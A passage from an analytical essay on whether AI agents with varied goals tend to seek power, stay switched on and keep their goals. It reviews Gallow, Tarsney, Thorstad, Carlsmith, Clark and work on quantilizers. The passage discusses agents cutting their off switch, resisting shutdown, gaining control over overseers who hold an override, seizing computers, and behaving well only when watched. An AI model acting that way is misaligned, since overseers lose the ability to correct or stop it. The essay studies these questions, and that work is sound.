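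- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can take a known prize or enter either of two lotteries, each with thousands of equally likely prizes. In a lottery, the prizes she likes and dislikes roughly cancel out, so its value to her is close to average. The known prize may be worth much more or much less. It is her favourite option about half the time, and each lottery is her favourite about a quarter of the time. (Gallow's proof of this bias assumes that the value of each world follows the same bell curve.)
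- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia will choose between prizes a and b, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever prize she now likes better. She is comparing one world with the better of two. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all. Today's prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. The robot in the corridor gave the same figures when its office had nine places to settle.

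Sia's bias towards keeping her desires supports one item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the others. Improving her own mind may leave more to chance, since she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards. For some goals, such as delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only cause delay.

Keeping more choices open can also mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game lasts up to five rounds, she has six plans: stop before any one of the five rounds, or play them all. Five of the six start with a round of roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play.

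### Similar worlds

An agent with a real goal usually values similar worlds similarly. Someone who wants coffee on desk 12 will want it there whether it came by the east lift or the west lift, whereas an agent with random desires might love one of these worlds and hate the other. This makes it hard to accept, for real goals, Gallow's assumption that how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

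This can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the robot can leave its off switch alone, hide it or cut it, and the coffee arrives with probability 70, 80 or 100 per cent respectively. On Gallow's assumptions, the robot has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each act, because "coffee, with the switch hidden" and "coffee, with the switch cut" are separate worlds with unrelated values. But if the robot cares only whether the coffee arrives, it cuts the switch if it wants coffee and leaves the switch alone if it wants none. It never has a reason to hide the switch, so the chance of hiding it drops from at least 25 per cent to zero.

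The bias towards having more choices can also weaken when the options have similar values. If today's prize is a cup of tea and the other nine are identical cups of coffee, Sia waits only if she prefers coffee to tea, so the chance that she waits falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. For the same reason, a large Dreamland might not attract many agents.

Despite this objection, the odds between leaving and cutting the switch remain even, provided the robot's goal is as likely to be keeping desk 12 free of coffee as getting coffee there. Nobody who builds a delivery robot would think those two goals equally likely, so a forecaster who knows even roughly what the robot is for has a reason to depart from even odds.

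### Power as a range of reachable results

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the convergence thesis, then shows that it may predict little. The agent in Tarsney's model maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. It faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Tarsney assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that no range of utility functions is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

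Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, which concern an agent with random goals choosing between two situations, one of which ranks higher in power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it always does so with probability 1. Each condition has to hold for every way of drawing the utility functions that satisfies his assumptions.

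Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Suppose an old vending machine delivers the drink the robot asks for half the time, and each of two other drinks a quarter of the time. A new machine delivers the requested drink 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. By choosing its button at random in the right proportions, the robot can get any of the old machine's lotteries from the new one. Whichever drink it likes best, it can also get a better lottery from the new machine than any the old one offers. Unless it is indifferent between the drinks, it will choose the new machine, and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it.

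The new machine's set of lotteries extends beyond the old machine's in every direction. Tarsney also considers looser definitions of a larger set. Under some of them, the larger set only has to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, such as the same probabilities with coffee and tea swapped.

| How the larger set of lotteries relates to the smaller one | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
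| It contains the smaller set and something more | Strict |
| It extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | Absolute |
| It contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set and something more | Weak |
| It extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

The third row is only weak, because an extra option may be of no use. Suppose machine A gives coffee, tea or water with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Machine B offers a choice between two lotteries over the same drinks, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. Machine B offers more options, since its first lottery is machine A's with coffee and tea swapped, and its second is extra. But a robot that prefers coffee to tea chooses A, and one that prefers tea chooses B, so the two machines are equally likely to be chosen.

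Survival fits the first row if a robot that stays on can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off, because being on then offers every result that being off does. Gallow warns that definitions of this kind can make the thesis true but uninteresting, because any ability that has no downside is worth having, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney answers that simple results can still be informative. For instance, they imply that some agents will give something up or run a risk for more power. But he accepts that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so one option's lotteries will rarely contain all of the other's.

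### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that a measure of power cannot be convergent if it can compare any two situations, as a forecaster would like it to. An example with two machines and four drinks (coffee, tea, water and soup) is enough to show why.

The first machine lets the robot exclude one drink, then delivers one of the other three, each with probability 1/3. The second lets it favour one drink, which arrives with probability 1/2, while each of the others arrives with probability 1/6. One robot dislikes soup and is equally happy with any other drink, so soup is worth 0 to it and each of the others is worth 1. Another robot likes only coffee, so coffee is worth 1 to it and each of the others is worth 0.

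| | Exclude one drink | Favour one drink |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that dislikes only soup | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Robot that likes only coffee | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The robots choose opposite machines whichever drink is the exception, so someone who draws robots at random can leave the choice of drink entirely open. Almost all the robots will choose the excluding machine if almost all of them dislike just one drink, and the favouring machine if almost all of them like just one. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's assumptions, so whichever machine a ranking puts first, it will be wrong about one of them.

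For other robots, the choice depends on all four values. Let a, b, c and d be the values of the drinks from best to worst. The machine that excludes the worst drink has an expected value of (a + b + c)/3, and the machine that favours the best has an expected value of (3a + b + c + d)/6. The excluding machine is better exactly when the two middle drinks are together worth more than the best and worst together (b + c > a + d). If each value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, this happens half the time. A forecaster who knows how many drinks a robot dislikes can do better than even odds, but knowing that number is already knowing something about the robot's goal.

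Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives an agent the highest possible expected utility, whatever it wants, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Suppose a third machine always delivers the drink the robot asks for. For the robot that likes only coffee, this machine is worth 1, compared with 1/2 for the favouring machine, so it would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of getting nothing to reach the new machine. The robot that dislikes only soup already gets 1 by excluding soup, so it has no reason to take any risk.

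How much the thesis predicts about future AI systems therefore depends partly on what those systems could gain. If some have a real chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to find it tempting, unless they would do very well without it or the downsides are very large. If they face many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, pursuing power is very risky and closes off other options, and the thesis may predict little. One agent's power, in his sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza.

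### What the results assume

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent cares about | The states it passes through, with rewards added up over time | Whole worlds, including what it did | Final outcomes |
| How its goals vary | Every rearrangement of a reward function counts equally | The value of each world is independent of the others and symmetric around a common average | Swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to the odds |
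| Which choices it faces | Those where one option's possible futures include a copy of the other's | Any one-off choice, and some sequences | Any finite sequence of choices and chance events |
| How it chooses | It follows an optimal policy, and for the shutdown result it cares about the unlimited future | It maximises expected utility | It maximises expected utility and expects to keep doing so with the same utilities |

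The results are more alike than their titles suggest. In all three, an agent with random goals tends to prefer the option that leaves it more choices later, if the options are otherwise alike. The results differ on how certain this is, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent may care about. Tarsney's robot always takes the better vending machine because only the drink matters to it, whereas Gallow's Sia might refuse it because she might dislike worlds in which she used that machine. Tarsney accepts that if agents could have such aversions, no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suspects that an agent with unknown goals would still be more likely than not to choose power, since it is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it.

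An observer of a real system usually has a shorter list of possible goals than any of these models allows. The delivery robot's goal might have been to put coffee on desk 12, to put coffee beside the lamp or to put weight on the pressure pad. It can't deliver anything while it is off, so all three goals give it some reason to stay on, whether or not it would resist someone switching it off. The observer can work this out from the three goals without a theorem about goals in general, and can also spot exceptions. A robot whose goal was a full battery, for example, would do just as well switched off on its charger.

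## If a goal makes something useful, will the agent pursue it?

The delivery robot has a reason to stay on, but that doesn't mean it will act on that reason. Bostrom's wording makes this distinction easy to miss because one sentence states both that certain means are useful for many goals and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and notes that many later authors state only the first when they define instrumental convergence.

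Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Arguments for an AI catastrophe need the stronger claim that many agents are likely to pursue things that would help them achieve their goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

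Gallow draws the same distinction and thinks the word "incentivised" obscures it. Someone who says an agent "will be incentivised" to get rich may mean that the agent would benefit from being rich, or that it would be rational for the agent to try to get rich. Gallow says he might benefit from being a billionaire but isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

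### What a key card is worth

Suppose a key card would let the delivery robot use a service lift that never breaks down. With the card, the robot is sure to deliver hot coffee, which is worth 1 to it. The ordinary lift works seven times in ten, so without the card the trip is worth 0.7. Having the card would help, but the robot has to ask the porter for it.

Whether the robot gains by asking the porter depends largely on what happens if he refuses. Suppose he agrees with probability p. If the robot can still use the ordinary lift after a refusal, asking improves the chance that the coffee arrives, however small p is. If a porter who refuses also locks the robot in a cupboard, so that no coffee arrives, asking improves that chance only if p is above 0.7. To predict what the robot will do, an evaluator has to know how likely it thinks it is to succeed and what it expects to happen if it fails.

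Asking may also take time. If the coffee goes cold while the robot looks for the porter, the trip is worth at most 0.4, and the robot does better to take the ordinary lift even if the porter always agrees. For the same reason, Gallow's agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible wouldn't stop to gather resources, develop technology or improve its own mind first. The goal "bring milk" alone doesn't rule out a year of preparation, so an evaluator also needs to know how much the agent minds delay.

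Using a means can use up something the agent wants for another purpose. If one trip in the service lift drains so much battery that the robot misses its next two deliveries, using the card gains the robot 0.3 on this trip and loses it 1.4 on the others. That loss matters if the robot cares about the day's total, but not if it cares only about this cup. Extra options can also have drawbacks. Gallow points out that choosing from a longer menu takes more effort, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment.

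An agent may also have other goals that conflict with the means. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together, because these might include respect for what people want. A forecaster has to know what the other goals are and how much weight each one has. Suppose the porter always agrees, but the robot dislikes interrupting him. If an interruption is worth −0.2 to the robot, asking is worth 0.8 and it asks. If an interruption is worth −0.5, asking is worth only 0.5 and it takes the ordinary lift. In both cases the robot wants to deliver hot coffee and would rather not bother people, so knowing only that isn't enough to predict whether it will ask.

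A side constraint is a limit on which actions an agent will take, whatever they would achieve. Suppose the porter has left the card on his desk. One robot never takes things without permission, while a second counts doing so as a loss of 5. Neither takes the card for an ordinary cup of coffee, the first because of its constraint and the second because the gain is only 0.3. If hot coffee were worth 1,000, taking the card would gain 300, so the second robot would take it and the first still wouldn't. An evaluator who had watched only ordinary deliveries couldn't tell the two robots apart.

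Some arguments about shutdown assume that no such constraint exists. Thorstad examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably act to prevent the pressing. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent with a constraint against tampering violates that assumption. Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which will drop something it wants to eat when he asks, so knowing only its tastes would lead someone to predict its behavior wrongly.

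### When does an action promote a goal?

Bostrom concludes that almost any superintelligent agent would have an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the inference at this earlier step. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so the conclusion depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two main accounts of promotion in the philosophical literature supports Bostrom's conclusion.

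On the probability-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline:

P(goal | action) > baseline

Choosing the baseline is hard. If it is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But doing nothing does promote a job applicant's goal of getting the job if any follow-up email would annoy the committee. The baseline could instead be the chance of success just before the agent acts. In another of Sharadin's examples, an academic has a 95 per cent chance of tenure by publishing regularly, 75 per cent by publishing now and then, and almost none by never publishing. The academic is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so the chance of tenure beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75 per cent, so on this baseline it counts as working against tenure,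 even though it is far better than never publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too, so a claim that sounds alarming can be harmless. Eating people would serve almost any goal of Brett's better than eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless he often has to choose between the two.

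Acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but for many goals it is no better than acquiring a moderate amount. A person with a million dollars is no more likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum than a person with one dollar, and someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by getting rich. The danger depends on the comparison with moderate amounts. Agents rarely have to choose between extreme amounts and none, and Sharadin notes that a basic income could spare them that choice.

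Sharadin is right that Bostrom's claim is incomplete without the alternatives, but comparing actions doesn't block the inference by itself. An agent that maximises expected utility already compares all its options, and acquiring a lot of resources might still be the best one. The gum example also has a weakness. The price might have gone up to $1.10, in which case one dollar isn't enough. Having a million therefore does make success slightly more likely, and on this account any increase counts. The buyer has no reason to pursue the million because getting it would take years and the buyer wants gum now. Delay was also the obstacle in the milk example.

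Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi. More resources might always help with these, but trying to get extreme amounts is harder than trying to get moderate amounts and can fail more disastrously. This reply doesn't work for an agent that maximises the expected number of digits. Suppose a modest plan has a 90 per cent chance of yielding a trillion digits, and an attempt to seize the world's computers has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a thousand trillion. If each plan yields nothing when it fails, the expected numbers of digits are 0.9 trillion and 100 trillion, so the agent will attempt the seizure even though it will probably fail. Sharadin also replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. That is a good answer to Bostrom, who wants to predict behaviour without knowing the goal, but an evaluator who has identified a system's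 goal can check whether it is open-ended.

On the fit-based account, by contrast, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world a better match for what the goal describes. Someone who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal with each grain counted. Getting rich doesn't add to the count, so Sharadin concludes that acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them.

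This would block the inference, but it would also block ordinary predictions. The delivery robot calls the lift on every trip, but calling the lift doesn't by itself put any coffee on desk 12, so it wouldn't count as promoting the delivery. A supporter could instead judge fit by everything that later follows from the action. Calling the lift would then promote the delivery, but acquiring resources would also promote the sand count whenever it led to more counting. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters usually combine fit with probability, which brings back the comparison between alternatives.

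### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Bostrom's list of means includes keeping one's final goals, and many writers think the case for this one is especially strong. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an entity that cares only about maximising a utility function will never take an action it can foresee would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original function.

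Keeping a goal doesn't always help an agent achieve it. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The agent could keep its goal by never pressing the left button, but then it would never achieve that goal. It does better by letting its goal change back and forth.

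Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the general claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating it.

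Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never irrational. Their argument resembles a familiar point about people who have an end but don't intend the means they believe necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a view on which such people can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the belief that the means are necessary, or dropping the end.

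Critics replied to the paper in *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One argued that Marian is irrational when she decides on the first day not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and can see that it won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer has the goal. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it later counts as failing. That answer is convincing if on the first day Marian wants a blue wall, and not merely to act on whatever goal she has at the time.

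Another participant expressed the difference as two quantities that an agent might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Each is the expected total value of the states sₜ that the world goes through. V₀ scores every state by the goal the agent has now, and Vₜ scores each state by the goal the agent will have at that time. Marian presses the button if she maximises the first. If she maximises the second, she has no such reason to press it, and she might even prefer to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as leaving the wall alone.

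Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function and isn't a prediction of what an agent will do. He agreed that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI system might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing problem is therefore little reason to expect that a particular system will let its goal change. But it shows that "it wants a blue wall" is an incomplete description, because an evaluator also has to know whether the system judges the future by its present goal or by the goal it will have then.

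### The case for expecting pursuit

Thorstad's main target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that power is useful for almost any objective, nearly by definition. Carlsmith accepts that most people don't seem to seek much power. He says this is because they are about as capable as their peers and are limited by laws, time and ethical scruples. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system that could gain power that easily might behave very differently from a typical person.

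Carlsmith expects a system to seek power by default if it is planning towards a goal its designers didn't intend, gaining power would serve that goal in its situation, and it understands the world well enough to see this. He reasons that a system that didn't seek power under these conditions would have to keep passing over plans it could see would work. He treats this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might wrongly send electricity to only one of two towns without ever considering hacking into more computers. Training might also discourage such plans.

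The cheque and the bank robbery both offer easy money, but taking the cheque harms nobody, so Thorstad could take it and still not rob the bank. Carlsmith's example therefore supports expecting an agent to pursue something useful when only effort and risk would deter it. If the agent also cares about the people it would harm, making power easy to get may not be enough to make it seek power.

Carlsmith would reply that a misaligned system may not care about those people. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to disempower anyone. To do that, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad doubts that capable language models will be so badly misaligned.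 He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with such a plan when somebody proposes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it arrived at the plan by itself halfway through a long task.

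Some people argue that the costs of gaining resources shrink as agents become more able. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low assumes something about its desires. That is a good objection when the cost comes from a competing goal, since being more persuasive wouldn't make a robot mind interrupting the porter any less. But ability can reduce the risk of failure whatever the agent wants. If the porter locks up robots he refuses, a robot with a 50 per cent chance of persuading him takes the ordinary lift, while one with a 90 per cent chance asks for the card. Ability can also improve the alternatives. A robot that could repair the ordinary lift to work 99 times in 100 would gain only 0.01 from having the card, so it would have less reason to ask for it.

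*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a case for convergence that doesn't depend on how goals vary. People who can override an agent might revoke its goal at any moment. If the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, this possibility lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve, so other things equal, it would gain from making an override less likely. Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare may not remove this incentive. Killing everyone would defeat the goal, but suppose the goal is the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom hold the override. If everyone's welfare counts equally, ruining the lives of those ten would sacrifice at most a hundred-thousandth of the goal. On Clark's assumptions, the agent would benefit from gaining control over them if that secured more of the goal than it sacrificed.

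Clark concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive, but not what it will do. The agent might make an override less likely by removing or influencing its overseers, by complying so well that nobody wants to intervene, or by becoming indispensable. Which of these it does, if any, depends on how their disadvantages compare. An agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes also has a reason to leave them in charge, however few they are.

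Training may lead an agent more directly to pursue what is useful. Carlsmith points out that many valuable tasks, such as running a business or a series of experiments, seem to call for systems that choose actions by their long-term results. If developers train systems on such tasks and score only the results, training will favour systems that acquire whatever helps. OpenAI saw a simple version of this in two teams of agents it trained to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade their room with blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room.

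Nothing in that game penalised the hiders for taking the ramp. If developers penalised every delivery robot that took the porter's card without permission during training, they would probably get robots that left it alone, at least when someone might notice. The card would be just as useful for delivering coffee with or without that penalty, so to predict whether a robot would take it, an evaluator would have to know how the developers had scored robots that did.

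## Does it matter how hard the agent pursues its goal?

The delivery robot might also leave the porter's card alone because it can manage without the card. If it accepts any plan worth at least 0.4, taking the ordinary lift, worth 0.7, is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon described human decisions this way in 1955 and 1956. He called this satisficing, an old Northumbrian word that means "satisfying", according to *Approaches of non-optimization* (Mallard, 2023).

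A satisficer looks at options until it finds one that meets a set standard, called its aspiration level, then stops. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that has to eat about once every two days. Any feeding ground that has food at least half the time meets its standard. If the standard lies between the best option and the second best, only the best passes, so satisficing becomes optimising.

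To predict what a satisficing agent will choose, an observer also needs to know its aspiration level, the average reward it counts as good enough. In Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's model, the agent picks the option with the highest n(E − R), where n is how many times it has tried the option, E is the option's average reward so far and R is the aspiration level. Suppose the agent has tried one feeding ground seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. If R is 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it returns to the ground it knows better. If R is 0.7, neither ground is good enough. The scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so it goes to the ground it knows less well.

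### Low standards, capped goals and search costs

People also use "satisficer" for agents that behave differently from Simon's. Suppose a meeting needs nine cups of coffee, and a robot accepts any plan whose expected delivery is at least nine cups. It would accept a 90 per cent chance of delivering ten cups, but also a one-in-a-million chance of delivering ten million, because the expected number is then ten.

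A robot with a capped goal would turn that gamble down, because it assigns a value of 1 to any outcome with nine or more cups and 0 to the rest. But it still maximises its chance of delivering at least nine cups, so after delivering them it may keep counting them in case it has made a mistake. Russell's coffee robot also has a capped goal, one cup of coffee, and it still gains from disabling its off switch if that raises the chance of delivery from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

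Other agents stop early only because further search isn't worth the effort. Suppose each plan a robot examines has a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, and examining a plan subtracts c from the robot's payoff. If its best plan so far is worth v, one more look improves on it by (1 − v)²/2 on average, so the robot should stop once v reaches 1 − √(2c). When c is 0.02, it stops at 0.8, as would a satisficer that accepts any plan worth at least 0.8. If a faster processor reduces c to 0.0002, the robot keeps looking until it finds a plan worth at least 0.98, while the satisficer still stops at 0.8. Someone who had watched both robots only on the old processor would have no reason to expect this difference.

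### A hundred acceptable plans

Suppose the robot's standard is to get the coffee to desk 12 within five minutes. A hundred plans would meet that standard, and three of them would injure someone on the way. The robot's goal doesn't mention injuries. How likely is the robot to hurt someone?

Suppose 3 per cent of a robot's acceptable plans would injure someone. If the robot picks any acceptable plan with equal probability, it has a 3 per cent chance of injuring someone. If it always searches in the same order and takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the chance is either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on that order. A robot that maximises speed injures someone every time if the fastest plan is harmful, and never if it isn't.

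Between these cases lies a robot that examines k acceptable plans at random and takes the fastest. If the three harmful plans are the three fastest, perhaps because they involve pushing through a crowd, it does harm whenever its sample includes one of them. For k = 10 the chance is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 27 per cent

For k = 50 it is 88 per cent. But if the harmful plans are the three slowest, comparing four plans is enough to avoid them.

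| How the robot chooses | Harmful plans are the three fastest | Harmful plans are the three slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Any acceptable plan at random | 3% | 3% |
| The first acceptable plan in a fixed order | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |
| The fastest of ten random plans | 27% | 0% |
| One of the ten fastest at random | 30% | 0% |
| The fastest plan | 100% | 0% |

Trying harder is dangerous only if harmful plans score well. That can easily happen when the score leaves out something people care about. For example, a plan that ignores bystanders can score well because it saves time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, but someone who selects very hard by a faulty test may end up with the rotten one.

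Designers should set a lower standard when they trust the score less. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that gets false readings of its reward in some states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √f and stays there, where f is the share of states that may give false readings. The standard is 0.9 if f is 1% and 0.5 if f is 25%. The agent does nearly as well as possible when f is small.

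### Sampling from a trusted distribution

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this kind of random choice into a decision rule with a guarantee. She calls an agent that follows the rule a quantilizer. The agent starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the distribution, and samples from those.

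Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it has to divide each probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never takes the others. For every action, then,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Adding this up over harmful actions gives P(harm) ≤ γ(harm) / q. If people would do something harmful one time in 10,000 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 1,000. It reaches that limit if every harmful action is in the best tenth, and does no harm if none is. The same reasoning limits the average cost of its actions to ten times the average under the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that no other rule with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

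Here the agent's decision rule constrains what it does. The derivation of the limit uses neither the agent's utility function nor a list of possible harms, so an evaluator who trusts the distribution can apply the limit without knowing the agent's goal. The limit also covers harms nobody has thought of.

The limit depends on the distribution, though, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but with q = 0.1 the limit is ten times the human error rate. If people spill the coffee on one trip in twenty, the quantilizer could spill it on up to half. *When to use quantilization* suggests that designers penalise common human mistakes, such as spills, directly in the reward function, since they ought to remember those. They can then rely on the quantilizer to limit the rare disasters they may have forgotten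 to penalise.

Designers will also be tempted to lower q, because the agent then performs better by its own measure. With harm at 1 in 10,000, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and at q = 0.0001 there is no limit. *Embedded Agency* cautions that performance may seem to improve until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

Long tasks are harder still. Suppose the robot floods the kitchen only if it takes two unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100 under the trusted distribution. People would do this once in 10,000 times. A robot that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 may take each action up to one time in ten, so it may flood the kitchen up to once in 100 times. Quantilizing once over complete policies would lower that limit to once in 1,000, but the number of policies grows so fast with the size of the task that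 this soon becomes infeasible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient method for tasks with many steps, assuming that the harm done at each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails here because neither action does any damage without the other.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. Other things equal, an agent that maximises a utility function U will achieve at least as much expected U as one that satisfices. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it can also meet that standard by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that when the original plan is complicated and rewriting is easy, rewriting is the easier way to meet the standard, and we should assume that satisficers are about as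 dangerous as maximisers.

The title of Armstrong's post is stronger than his argument supports. He shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan, but the agent may have many others. If the robot picks at random from a hundred acceptable plans, one of which is to become a maximiser, it rewrites itself 1 per cent of the time. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it rewrites itself if that plan comes up early enough in its search, which is plausible for a system that often edits its own code. One commenter objected that the behaviour of Armstrong's satisficer isn't well defined without a rule for choosing among acceptable options.

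Another commenter found a case where a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to rewrite itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her standard. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

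Sally runs into trouble because she applies her standard separately at each step. If she could commit to a complete strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. But she would then behave exactly as a maximiser would on the show, so an observer who expected her to settle for nine would still be wrong.

A satisficer can also stay as it is and build a maximiser to do the work, and the maximiser may keep going long after the satisficer's goal is met. MIRI replies that quantilizers can avoid this. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. If people in a delivery robot's position would build one once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special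 reason to keep its decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true, because the limit applies only to the decision to build something. That limit is reassuring for the delivery robot, but much less so for a system whose ordinary work is writing optimisation software, because its trusted distribution would include building maximisers.

An upper limit on the goal can remove the attraction of creating a maximiser. If the robot accepts only an expected delivery of between nine and eleven cups, a successor that maximises the number of cups would overshoot. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a satisficer with both a lower and an upper bound that doesn't turn into a maximiser, at least not directly. The post presents this satisficer as a curiosity with no direct use.

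### Agents that are easy to redirect

Turner and Tadepalli raise another doubt about satisficing, one that doesn't depend on the agent rewriting itself. They find that the theorem about optimal policies and shutdown doesn't require optimal agents.

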